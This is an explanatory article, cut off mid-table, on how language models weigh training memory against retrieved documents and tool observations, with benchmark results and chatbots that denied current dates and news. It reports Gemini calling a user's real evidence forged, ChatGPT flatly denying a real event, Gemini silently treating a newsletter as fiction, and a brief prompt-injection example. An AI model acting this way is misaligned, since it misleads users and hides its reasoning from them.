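# When language model agents ignore the observations and documents placed in their context

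## Two sources of an answer, and how they can disagree

Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A model can answer a question from what it learned in training or from the text it has just received, which may include the question itself, the conversation so far, a pasted document, or search results. Usually the two sources agree, or only one of them has relevant information. When they disagree, a model can ignore a correct document and repeat what it learned, or it can give up a correct answer because a document contradicts it. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on such disagreements, describes both tendencies.

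Researchers call the first source parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and training adjusts them using a vast body of text. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) defines parametric knowledge as what the weights encode as a result of training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) noted that models cannot easily expand or revise this knowledge. Augenstein also warns that methods for editing individual facts can unintentionally change others.

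The second source is the context, which is all the text a model can read while it produces an answer. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the developer's instructions, the tools, outside data and the message history as parts of it. The context changes with every message and is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves it, while the weights stay the same across conversations until the developer trains a new version.

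A model often needs both sources to answer a question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes test questions that a model can answer only by combining the supplied passage with what it remembers. For example, a bakery's notice that it closes on Bastille Day answers the question "Is it open on July 14?" only for a reader who knows that Bastille Day is July 14. A model that ignored its memory whenever it received a document would be unable to answer such questions.

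### Why memory and context come apart

The most common cause of disagreement is time. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, after which its training data contains little or nothing. According to Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5*, that model's training data ends in January 2026. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, when its knowledge was already more than four months out of date. The gap will exceed sixteen months by June 9, 2027, the earliest date Anthropic will retire it. Newer models have later cutoffs (Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1), but they still have a gap.

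Developers use the context to help make up for this gap. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude website and apps start every conversation with a block of text that includes the current date. The date indicates how much time has passed since the model's training data ends, but not what happened in that time.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies the missing facts. The software searches a collection of documents for passages that bear on the question and places them in the context, so that the model can answer from them. Lewis and colleagues, who gave the method its name, used 21 million passages from Wikipedia, and showed that replacing the collection updates the system's knowledge as the world changes. One version of their system computes the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* by summing over the retrieved passages *z*:

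p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the search component's relevance rating for a passage. The second is the probability that the model writes the answer after reading the question and the passage. The formula allows the second factor to be the same for every passage, in which case retrieval has no effect and the answer comes from the model's memory alone. Context sensitivity is how much an answer or action changes when the context changes. Because RAG doesn't change the model's weights, Xu and colleagues regard disagreements between passage and memory as inevitable.

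Models also learn errors from training. The text they learn from contradicts itself, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes the result as a conflict inside the memory, where the model gives different answers to similar questions. A model may also give the same wrong answer consistently if most of its training text on the subject repeated the mistake.

Some facts were never in the training data. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of customer support, where a model needs tools to fetch a customer's data and order history. Because the model learned in training how long parcels usually take, it can give that figure instead of the one for this customer's parcel.

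Sometimes the context invents or changes a rule, as when a family plays chess with a house rule or a shop accepts returns for ten days where most shops allow thirty. The text in the context then sets the fact, and general knowledge about chess or shops does not count against it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) illustrates a knowledge conflict, a case in which context and memory support different answers, with the sentence "The capital of France is London". A model should reject that sentence in a geography lesson but accept it at the start of an alternate-history novel, where it should also have the president live in London. The wording is the same in both, so the model has to use the rest of the context to decide whether to accept it.

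### One turn of an agent loop

Anthropic's short definition of an agent is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, writes its prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps the history. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffold" for the prompts and tool descriptions and calls the running loop a "harness". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, and this broader sense is more convenient here.

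Suppose a user writes to a shopping agent: "Is that coffee grinder still under 50 dollars? If so, order one." The model's training data contained many pages listing the grinder at 45 dollars, but the shop has since raised the price to 58.

The model first writes an action, a call to the shop's price tool with the name of the grinder. The scaffold recognises the call, sends the request to the shop, and receives a reply, called the observation, that the grinder costs 58 dollars and is in stock. The scaffold adds the observation to the end of the context and runs the model again. The model now writes a passage of reasoning, for instance that 58 dollars is above the limit and that it should not order. It then writes the next action, which might be a message to the user or a search for a cheaper shop.

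This alternation of reasoning, action and observation comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. In their notation the context at step *t* is the whole run of observations *o* and actions *a* up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The model chooses its next action based on the context cₜ. Reasoning counts as an action too, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. It only adds to the context the model reads at the next step. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can change what it does next, which allows the agent to correct itself.

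"Can" is the important word. The 58 dollars may fail to count at any of five points:

1. The agent does not look. It goes straight from the question to the order, on the strength of the 45 dollars in its memory.
2. The agent looks and disbelieves the result. It writes that 58 dollars must be a listing error or a different grinder, and carries on with 45.
3. The agent reads the result and does not take it up. Its reasoning neither accepts nor disputes the 58 dollars, and continues as if the shop had confirmed the old price.
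4. The agent takes the result up in its reasoning and acts otherwise. It writes that the grinder is over the limit, then places the order.
5. The agent acts on the result without telling the user of the conflict. It orders nothing and reports only that, so the user cannot tell a price rise from a fault at the checkout.

Telling which of these happened requires different kinds of evidence. The log of tool calls shows whether the agent looked. To tell whether it disbelieved what it found or overlooked it, one needs its written reasoning, and when it writes none, the two are hard to tell apart. Yao and colleagues give an example that resembles oversight, from a text game set in a house. The context shows that a sink basin holds no pepper shaker, but the agent, which writes no reasoning in this version, keeps acting as though the shaker were there. The last two points require comparing what the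 agent says with what it does. Anthropic makes the same comparison when it distinguishes an agent's closing message that a flight is booked from whether the database contains a reservation.

The scaffold itself can also lose an observation. To save space, some scaffolds delete old tool results or replace a long history with a summary, both of which Anthropic recommends for long tasks. If this removes the 58 dollar figure and the agent uses 45 instead, the model has not ignored the observation, because the figure was no longer in its context.

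### Who is right, and which source the model follows

Some items on that list can be good behaviour. An agent that needs the boiling point of water has little reason to look it up, and an agent whose price tool has broken should distrust the tool's output. Xu and colleagues trace conflicts between context and memory to two main causes: the world has changed since training, so the memory is out of date, or the context contains false text. An agent facing a conflict does not know in advance which has happened. Either source may be right and the model may follow either, which gives four possible outcomes.

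| | The context is right | The memory is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The model follows the context** | It updates correctly: the grinder now costs 58 dollars. | Over-reliance: the tool misplaces a decimal point, returns 4.50 dollars for a 45-dollar grinder, and the agent reports a bargain. |
| **The model follows its memory** | Under-reliance: the price has risen to 58 dollars and the agent still quotes 45. | It resists correctly: the agent treats 4.50 dollars as a fault and checks again. |

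*HealthContradict* (2025), which deals with conflicts over medical questions, turns the two bad outcomes into quantities. For the first, take the questions that a model answers wrongly without any document, and find the share that it still answers wrongly after reading a correct one:

P(wrong with a correct document | wrong with no document)

If a model misses 40 questions unaided and still misses 10 of them when given a correct document, the rate is 25 percent. *HealthContradict* calls this over-reliance on parametric knowledge or, equivalently, under-reliance on the context. The second quantity covers cases where the model answers correctly unaided but switches to a wrong answer after reading an incorrect document.

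The table is a simplification, because both sources can be wrong. For example, the model's memory may hold a price of 45 dollars and an old copy of the shop's page may show 52, while the price at the till is 58. "Right" also does not always have a single meaning. Augenstein separates static facts, which have only one version, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on the viewpoint. For a disputable fact, the best answer may be to report both versions. In other cases, it may be to abstain by admitting that one does not know.

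Context is newer than what a model learned in training and closer to the task, but always following it is the more useful rule only as long as the sources are good. Suppose the context is right in 90 of every 100 conflicts. A model that always follows it gets 90 right, and a model that never does gets at most 10. If both are then connected to a search engine that returns false pages in 90 of every 100 cases, the first model drops to 10 and the second can reach 90, although neither has changed its behaviour. The first model never rejects a correct document but accepts every false one, and the second does the reverse.

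People can also write text to manipulate the agents that read it. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026) describes attackers who hide instructions in emails and web pages, such as hidden text telling an agent to forward the user's private messages. Such an instruction differs from a false price, but a model that gives full weight to everything in its context has no defence against either. Honest text can mislead too. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes a reminder that a message may imply an attached file when the user forgot to upload one, so the model should check. Some tasks also require a model to question its context. A model that grades another model's answers is useless if it believes whatever it reads, and *Task Matters* (2025) warns that blind trust in context could be particularly harmful in such grading. Finally, if two retrieved documents contradict each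 other, the rule "always follow the context" does not determine which answer to give.

The opposite rule, never following the context, is more plainly wrong, because the model would gain nothing from retrieval or tools and could not even accept today's date. A model should change its answer when the evidence warrants it, which depends on how reliable the source is and on the prior, meaning how likely the model held the claim to be before it saw the observation. Developers know they have to teach this, and Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave lists advice on weighing search results of differing reliability among the guidelines it might give the model. Augenstein still considers the question of when context should override memory underexplored.

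### Why a misreading costs an agent more

When a chatbot misreads a document, the result is one wrong answer, and a person may notice it before anything follows. An agent keeps working, and Anthropic observes that its mistakes "can propagate and compound". This can happen because whatever the model writes joins the context for the next step. If the shopping agent writes at step two that the grinder costs 45 dollars, that sentence stays in the history beside the shop's price of 58 dollars. By step ten the agent may have placed the order and entered 45 dollars in the user's budget. The mistake began in the model's memory but is now part of the context, so an agent that reads its own history faithfully will repeat it. If the scaffold then condenses the history, the summary may keep the agent's figure and drop the shop's.

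The agent has more chances to catch the error later in the loop, because the checkout page and the receipt will show 58 dollars again. But it can miss each of these new observations at the same five points as the first, and the receipt arrives only after the user has paid.

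## Benchmarks that change the facts in a passage

A model that correctly answers a question about a passage may have used the passage or its memory, so researchers edit the passage to find out which. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) established the method that most later tests copy or challenge in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage records its declaration of war on Germany. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked again. If the model now answers "Taiwan", it has used the passage, and if it still answers "Germany", it has relied on memory.

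Software does the editing. It picks out questions whose answer is a name, a date or a number, draws another answer *a′* of the same type from the same collection, and writes it over every mention of the old answer *a* in the passage *c*. The question *q* stays as it was:

(q, a, c) → (q, a′, c′)

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the unedited passage. After the edit, a model can give the original answer, the substitute or something else. The memorization ratio sets the originals against the substitutes:

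M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of original answers and pₛ the share of substitutes. Suppose a model answers 100 edited questions and gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or 29 percent. The ratio excludes the 30 other answers, although most such answers are errors. A model with 2 originals, 5 substitutes and 93 other answers would also score 29 percent. For example, one edited passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of the restaurant name "El Pollo Loco". The model translated the name as "the oiled bird", which matches neither the passage nor the real meaning, "the crazy chicken".

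### From stubborn models to receptive ones

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues tested T5, a family of Google models, after further training on question answering, and found that the models often kept the original answer. Models trained on Natural Questions, a general question set, did so in up to 20 percent of cases. For models trained on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, the figure reached 75 percent. Larger models also kept the original answer more often. On questions from the training set, or with answers that occurred there, the rate rose from under 15 percent for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 percent for one with 11 billion.

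The models' tendency to ignore edited passages came partly from training. They ignored these passages more often when they had been trained with a poor search component, whose passages often lacked the answer, and less often when their training passages always contained the answer. This makes sense, since a model gains little in training from attending to useless text.

Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models many passages at once. They found that 2 to 15 percent of answers still came from memory when they edited every passage, and that the models tended to give the original answer when they edited only some. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that swapping words leaves clues to the original answer. For example, if "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital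 of the USA, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument.

Xie and colleagues first asked each model questions without documents and had it write the background to each answer. They then chose a different answer to each question and had ChatGPT write a coherent false passage from scratch to support it. They checked that each passage supported its answer, and discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text. Finally, the model chose between its original answer, the new one and "uncertain". The table gives the memorization ratio, in percent, for two of their eight models on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

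| Passages that support the model's memory | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 1 of 3 | 30.0 | 50.3 |
| 1 of 2 | 43.0 | 65.4 |
| 2 of 3 | 86.2 | 91.0 |
| 2 of 2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

When all the evidence contradicted their answers from memory, both models almost always changed them. With one supporting passage added, they kept those answers much more often, and GPT-4 did so in half the cases even when two of the three passages contradicted it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the label fits only part of the data. GPT-4 had answered about half of the PopQA questions correctly from memory, and for those the contrary passages were false, so preferring memory produced the right answer. The effect of passage order is harder to justify, because the order carried no information about which passage was true. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, had a ratio of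 33.3 percent when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came last.

Conflicting evidence is common in real search results. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran unambiguous factual questions through Google Search and had people read up to ten results for each. For about a quarter of the questions, the results gave more than one answer. The readers chose among the answers mainly by how much support each had, but also by how much they trusted the source and by their own common sense.

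### True passages against wrong memories

In most of these experiments the passage was false and the memory often true, but developers usually add retrieval to correct a memory that is wrong or out of date. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this second case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They asked models questions without documents, kept the questions where the genuine document contradicted a wrong answer, and then supplied that document. Across six question sets and three open models, the models kept their wrong answers in 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases. On NewsQA, the figure was below 1 percent, compared with up to 75 percent in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues.

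About a fifth of the models' answers changed but were still wrong, so models may misread the passage often even when they rarely repeat a memorized answer.

When a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared somewhere in the document. One question asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its earlier answer, Beyoncé. For Llama 2 7B, the old answer appeared in the document in 32 to 88 percent of the failures, depending on the question set, compared with 5 to 28 percent of all the conflicts. To test whether this caused the failures, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the document under the heading "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the share of kept answers rose from 0.4 to 12.0 percent. Blanking out the wrong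 answer in documents that contained it had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 1.4 to 0.7 percent on Natural Questions.

Kortukov and colleagues conclude that ignored documents are not a significant practical problem. Their evidence supports this when a model receives a single, relevant document that contains the right answer, as every model in the study did. An agent's search often fails to return such a document. A model's memory may also be weak on the questions it gets wrong, which would make it easier for a document to change its answer.

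### ClashEval

If a test scores whether answers are true, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring the passages when they are all false, or by copying from them when they are all true. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) includes both conflicts in which the passage is right and conflicts in which it is wrong. It has about 1,300 questions in six domains: drug dosages, sports records, news, dates, people's names and places. Each question came with a real text containing the answer, which the researchers then changed by varying amounts.

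For dosages, records and news figures, they multiplied the true number by each of ten factors ranging from 0.1 to 10. They moved years in 20-year steps, up to 100 years earlier or later. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface. Each model answered once without the text and once with it. The table shows how often, in percent, the models made each of the two errors.

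| Model | Adopted a wrong passage when its memory was right | Kept a wrong memory when the passage was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 5.7 |

Every model was far more likely to over-rely on the text than to under-rely on it. GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a false one in three out of five cases, but it rarely kept a wrong answer when the text was right. Claude Opus accepted corrections about as well as GPT-4o and was about half as likely to accept a false claim.

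In the earlier example, the passage is right in 90 of every 100 conflicts and the model's memory is right in the other 10. At the rates Wu and colleagues measured, GPT-4o would answer about 85 of those 100 correctly and Claude Opus about 87. If the passage were right in only 10 and the model's memory in 90, GPT-4o would answer about 38 correctly and Claude Opus about 62. ClashEval contains many more false passages than an ordinary search would return, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating its rates as those of everyday use.

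Models were less likely to adopt a passage's altered value when it was further from the truth and when they were more confident in their prior answer. Wu and colleagues made a rough estimate of this confidence by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens, or pieces of text, in its answer. In the domain with the strongest effect, the share of answers that followed the passage was 4.5 percentage points lower for each ten-point rise in this average. In the domain with the weakest effect, it was one point lower.

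This suggested a correction that needs no training. The software asks the question twice, with and without the passage, and keeps whichever answer has the higher average token probability. For GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 61.5 to 69.3 percent. But the two sets of probabilities are not directly comparable, because those for answers given with a passage cluster near the top of the scale, while those for answers from memory spread almost evenly along it. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked each probability within its own group, with or without a passage, and compared the ranks, which raised accuracy to 75.4 percent.

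With this improvement, GPT-4o adopted wrong passages about two-thirds less often but kept wrong answers from memory four times as often, though from a low base. This is a net benefit on ClashEval because false passages are so common there, but it could do more harm than good when most documents are reliable. Token probability is also an inconsistent guide to accuracy. On the questions about names, Llama 3 gave its unaided answers an average probability of 77 percent, but only 16.5 percent were correct.

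### When the user is also a source

A chatbot often receives a claim from the person it is talking to as well as from a document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, presented 27 models with both, using multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. The models came from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Each prompt attributed a right or wrong answer to the user, to a document, to both or to neither. Li and colleagues then calculated two rates for each source:

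- P(keeps its answer | its answer is right, the source is wrong)
- P(adopts the source's answer | its answer is wrong, the source is right)

A model counts as "selective" if it accepts correct claims more than 50 percent of the time and resists wrong ones more than 50 percent of the time, because it can then tell correct claims from wrong ones at least some of the time. Most models were "impressionable", accepting correct claims in roughly 80 to 90 percent of cases but resisting wrong ones in 30 to 40 percent. This agrees with ClashEval's finding, which came from different questions and mostly different models.

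Models gave more weight to documents than to users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. In the Llama family, this preference appeared only after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The preference nearly vanished when Li and colleagues replaced bare claims such as "the answer is X" with claims that fitted the details of the question. Anyone who writes into the context can add an attribution such as "according to a document".

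### Measuring how far a passage moves a model

All of these rates count final answers, so they miss a passage that lowers a model's confidence from 95 to 55 percent without changing its choice. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the shift in the whole range of possible answers. Their persuasion score belongs to one context *c* and one question *q*:

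ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

The sum runs over all possible answers *a*. p(a | c, q) is the probability that the model gives answer *a* after reading the context, and p(a | q) is the probability of that answer averaged over the contexts the model might have read. If the two are equal for every answer, the score is zero and the context had no influence. The score is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm instead of base 2.

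The susceptibility score belongs to the question and the person or thing it asks about. It is the average persuasion over all contexts, weighted by how likely each one is:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

This quantity is the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much one learns about the answer by finding out which context the model read.

Suppose the shop's page for the coffee grinder is equally likely to show 45 or 58 dollars. One model repeats the price on the page with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise gives the other price. Averaged over both pages, each price has a probability of 50 percent, so each page has a persuasion score of 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats, and the susceptibility is also 0.37. A second model scores zero because it answers 45 dollars with a probability of 90 percent whichever page it reads. A model that always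 copies the page scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum for two equally likely prices.

These scores measure how sensitive a model is to context, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. The formulas don't account for whether an answer is true, so a model that swaps a right answer for a wrong one can score the same as a model that does the reverse. Li and colleagues also tracked whether confidence in the right answer rose or fell. Correct claims raised it by about 2 bits on average, while wrong claims on the common-sense questions lowered it by 7.3 bits. Each bit lost halves the probability, so a 7.3-bit drop cuts it by a factor of more than 100.

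### What the task asks for

The same sensitivity can help in one task and hurt in another. *Task Matters* kept the conflicting facts the same and varied the instructions. Depending on the task, the model had to copy a sentence from the passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from memory alone, or report both views. The passages agreed with the model's memory, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, one passage attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to the planet's gravity, and another attributed them to a dance party.

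OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 percent on the memory-only tasks when the passage agreed with its memory. When the passage plausibly contradicted its memory, it scored 33.7 percent, even though it was instructed to use its own knowledge. With absurd passages, it scored 71.8 percent. On the passage-only tasks, absurd passages lowered its score by about 31 points because its memory interfered with its use of the passage. Neither kind of conflict had much effect on its ability to copy a sentence.

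Repeating the passage several times in the prompt made models rely on it more. On tasks that depended on the passage, this worked about as well as adding a reasoned explanation. An agent's history often contains the same claim several times, in a tool's reply, the agent's own notes and a later summary, so the agent may rely more on that claim even though the repetition adds no evidence.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) proposes that earlier results disagree because they come from different situations. When a model sees only a contradicting document, its response depends mostly on how coherent the document is. When the model's own answer is also under consideration, the response depends on how well the model knows the fact. When the task names the source to use, the response depends on that instruction. Jeripity Venkata tested the scheme on five models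 with 450 PopQA questions, each preceded by a single false sentence.

Given only the false sentence and the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. When the models first answered without the sentence and then received it in the next message, the rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent. A fact's fame now made a difference, with GPT-5.5 giving the false answer for 94.6 percent of obscure facts and 71.0 percent of famous ones. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the model having already committed to an answer. But the second message also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which the simpler prompt lacked, and this may account for some of the drop.

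He also compared questions that the models answered correctly on their own with those they got wrong. When the prompt included Llama 4 Maverick's earlier answer, the model accepted the false sentence for 83.0 percent of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6 percent of those it had got right. This supports the suspicion that Kortukov and colleagues chose the easier cases by studying only wrong memories, although the other four models showed no significant gap.

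The largest effect came from the instructions. Told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. Told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in view, they differed widely:

| Model | Gave the document's false answer when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8% |
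| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude could therefore keep the two sources separate when the prompt told them which to use. They almost always accepted a lone false sentence, apparently more by default than because they couldn't recall the fact. This may not generalise, since GPT-5.2's performance collapsed on the memory-only tasks of *Task Matters*. Those tasks used passages that were longer and more convincing than a single sentence, and their instructions may have been less emphatic than a warning that the document could contain errors.

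### Is "Taiwan" a correct answer?

Longpre and colleagues treat the substitute as the answer a model should give. *Task Matters* objects that tests of this kind assume a model should follow the context over what it learned in training, when in many tasks it should not. For example, a person who asks whom the United States fought in 1917 wants the answer "Germany", and a model that answers "Taiwan" because the passage was altered misinforms them.

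The defence of using false passages is that they show whether a model answers from the passage or from memory. With a true passage, both give the same answer unless the model's memory is wrong. A false passage also stands in for a future change. Nobody can yet write a test about the winner of a 2030 election, but changing a name in an old article poses a similar problem, because the text disagrees with the training data and the model has to report the text.

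This defence holds when the model has a reason to treat the passage as the authority. Longpre and colleagues had trained their models to answer from passages, and Xie and colleagues instructed theirs to do so. The defence is weaker when the model is given only a false sentence and a question, with no instructions. In one of the sentences in Jeripity Venkata's test, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king of about 1800 BCE, is the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model that repeats this without being told to rely on the passage has shown that it can read, but also that it will accept very implausible claims.

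Some real tasks require a model to stay faithful to a text that contradicts its memory. *Task Matters* describes a passage that recommends sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. One model summarised it faithfully. GPT-4o was asked to judge whether that summary matched the reference, but marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. On 50 such judgments, GPT-4o agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other.

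These benchmarks cover a narrow part of the problem for agents. The researchers put the passage in front of the model, so the tests don't measure whether an agent would have looked for it. A model that scores high for following passages would also follow corrupted tool returns. The scoring also usually allows only one answer per question. DeepSeek V3 gave neither the remembered nor the false answer in a quarter of Jeripity Venkata's two-message trials, so he had to check whether hedged replies distorted his results. If a shopping agent reported that "the page shows 4.50 dollars, but this grinder usually costs about 45", its reply would fit none of the usual categories, although it would be more useful to the user than either price alone.

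## Chatbots that denied the date and the news

In most of the benchmarks above, models accepted what they read even when it was false. In two incidents in the winter of 2025–26, chatbots instead told people that facts newer than their training data were false.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, tried it a day early and could not convince it that the year was no longer 2024. Its training data ran only through 2024, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). In Karpathy's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, he kept supplying articles and images, and Gemini kept calling them fake. It accused him of using generative AI and pointed to supposed signs of forgery in real Wikipedia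 entries and in the thumbnails of his Google Image Search results.

Karpathy then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, Gemini searched, read the current headlines, accepted the date and apologised. Karpathy thinks he may have had an early version whose system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which can include the current date) was out of date. If so, part of the context may have supported the wrong year.

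The articles and the search results presumably agreed about the year, so Gemini seems to have accepted the search results because of their source. A user can forge anything he pastes into a conversation more easily than he can forge the results of Google's own tool. If so, Gemini followed a sensible rule about sources, but was so confident the year was 2024 that nothing from the user could change its answer.

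Other users found that chatbots sometimes doubted search results too. One told Mowshowitz's readers that the model in the code editor Cursor often doubted the date, even after searching the web. In February 2026 the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described asking Gemini who led the Department of War. Gemini correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but first wrote in its reasoning that the search results suggested "alternate reality or satire". Developers put the current date in the prompt to prevent this confusion, but on another question Gemini cited that date as further evidence that someone was testing it.

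According to the post, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer after these detours, so they mainly wasted time and computation. A user who doesn't open the reasoning may never learn of the doubt. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit an issue. In its reasoning, the model treated the newsletter as fiction set in a future where a model called GPT-5 existed. It then returned ordinary editing suggestions without mentioning any of this, so she could not have corrected the mistake from the reply alone.

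An earlier model had shown the same tendency. In April 2025 a developer posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's forum, after the model had attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty clock on the user's computer. When the developer questioned this, the model apologised for its "complete error" but then described April 3, 2025 as about a year away, still treating the current year as 2024.

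### ChatGPT, Perplexity and the capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, which advertises answers drawn from the web in real time, rejected the premise of the question and wrote that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". The AI critic Gary Marcus recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake. They must have found the news through some kind of search, since it was too recent to be in any training data.

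Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT Barrett used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Marcus, whom Barrett had consulted, also blamed training, saying language models on their own are inevitably stuck in the past.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The center repeated the question on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching costs money and slows replies, so chatbots use automated systems to choose which questions need it. The companies do not disclose how these systems work.

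The Tow Center's explanation is better than stale training. Stale training explains the content of the wrong answer, but every chatbot in Barrett's test had a knowledge cutoff and two of them still answered correctly. However, the Tow Center's retest is weak evidence because it came two days later. Marcus had tried ChatGPT within a couple of hours of the failure, found that it now answered correctly, and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem. If he was right, the retest shows the effect of the patch, and the original failure may not have been due to chance. Asking the same question a few dozen times on the first morning would have helped show whether chance was the cause.

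Perplexity's case is less clear. A spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system therefore spent less computation on the answer, which may have come from old data. The phrase "as of late 2025" doesn't show whether Perplexity skipped the search or found only pages written before the raid.

The two incidents are therefore different failures on the earlier list of ways to lose an observation. Karpathy's Gemini had the articles in its context and rejected them, like the shopping agent that treats the 58-dollar price as a listing error. ChatGPT apparently did not search, like the agent that orders the grinder at a remembered price. A better decision about when to search would have fixed ChatGPT's answer but not Gemini's.

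ChatGPT's second mistake was to deny that the event happened. Training data that ends in September 2024 can't show whether something happened in January 2026, so even without a search, the model should have answered only that it had no record of the event. The Tow Center worries that such confident denials may persuade users that someone has deceived them.

### Why real news can look invented

For older events, a gap in a model's memory is useful evidence. Suppose someone claims that American troops captured the president of Venezuela in 2019. A model that learned from a great many articles written that year, none of which mentions such a thing, can safely reject the claim. For an event after the cutoff, the gap is there whether or not the event took place:

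P(no record | it happened) = P(no record | it did not happen) = 1

The model can still estimate how plausible the claim is, but plausibility is a poor test of news, because news outlets often report events for being unusual. Several improbable events in a row can make a true account of a year seem fictional.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, measured how badly models do at this, using systems that search the news and then forecast outcomes such as share prices, elections and sports results. For each question, a separate model wrote one fake news-wire report of an invented event. The genuine articles came from two-week windows in 2026. The models knew nothing about this period. When asked about some 20 events of that year without documents, every model answered "unknown" each time.

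They showed four models each passage alone, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated.

| Model | Fake passages called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% |

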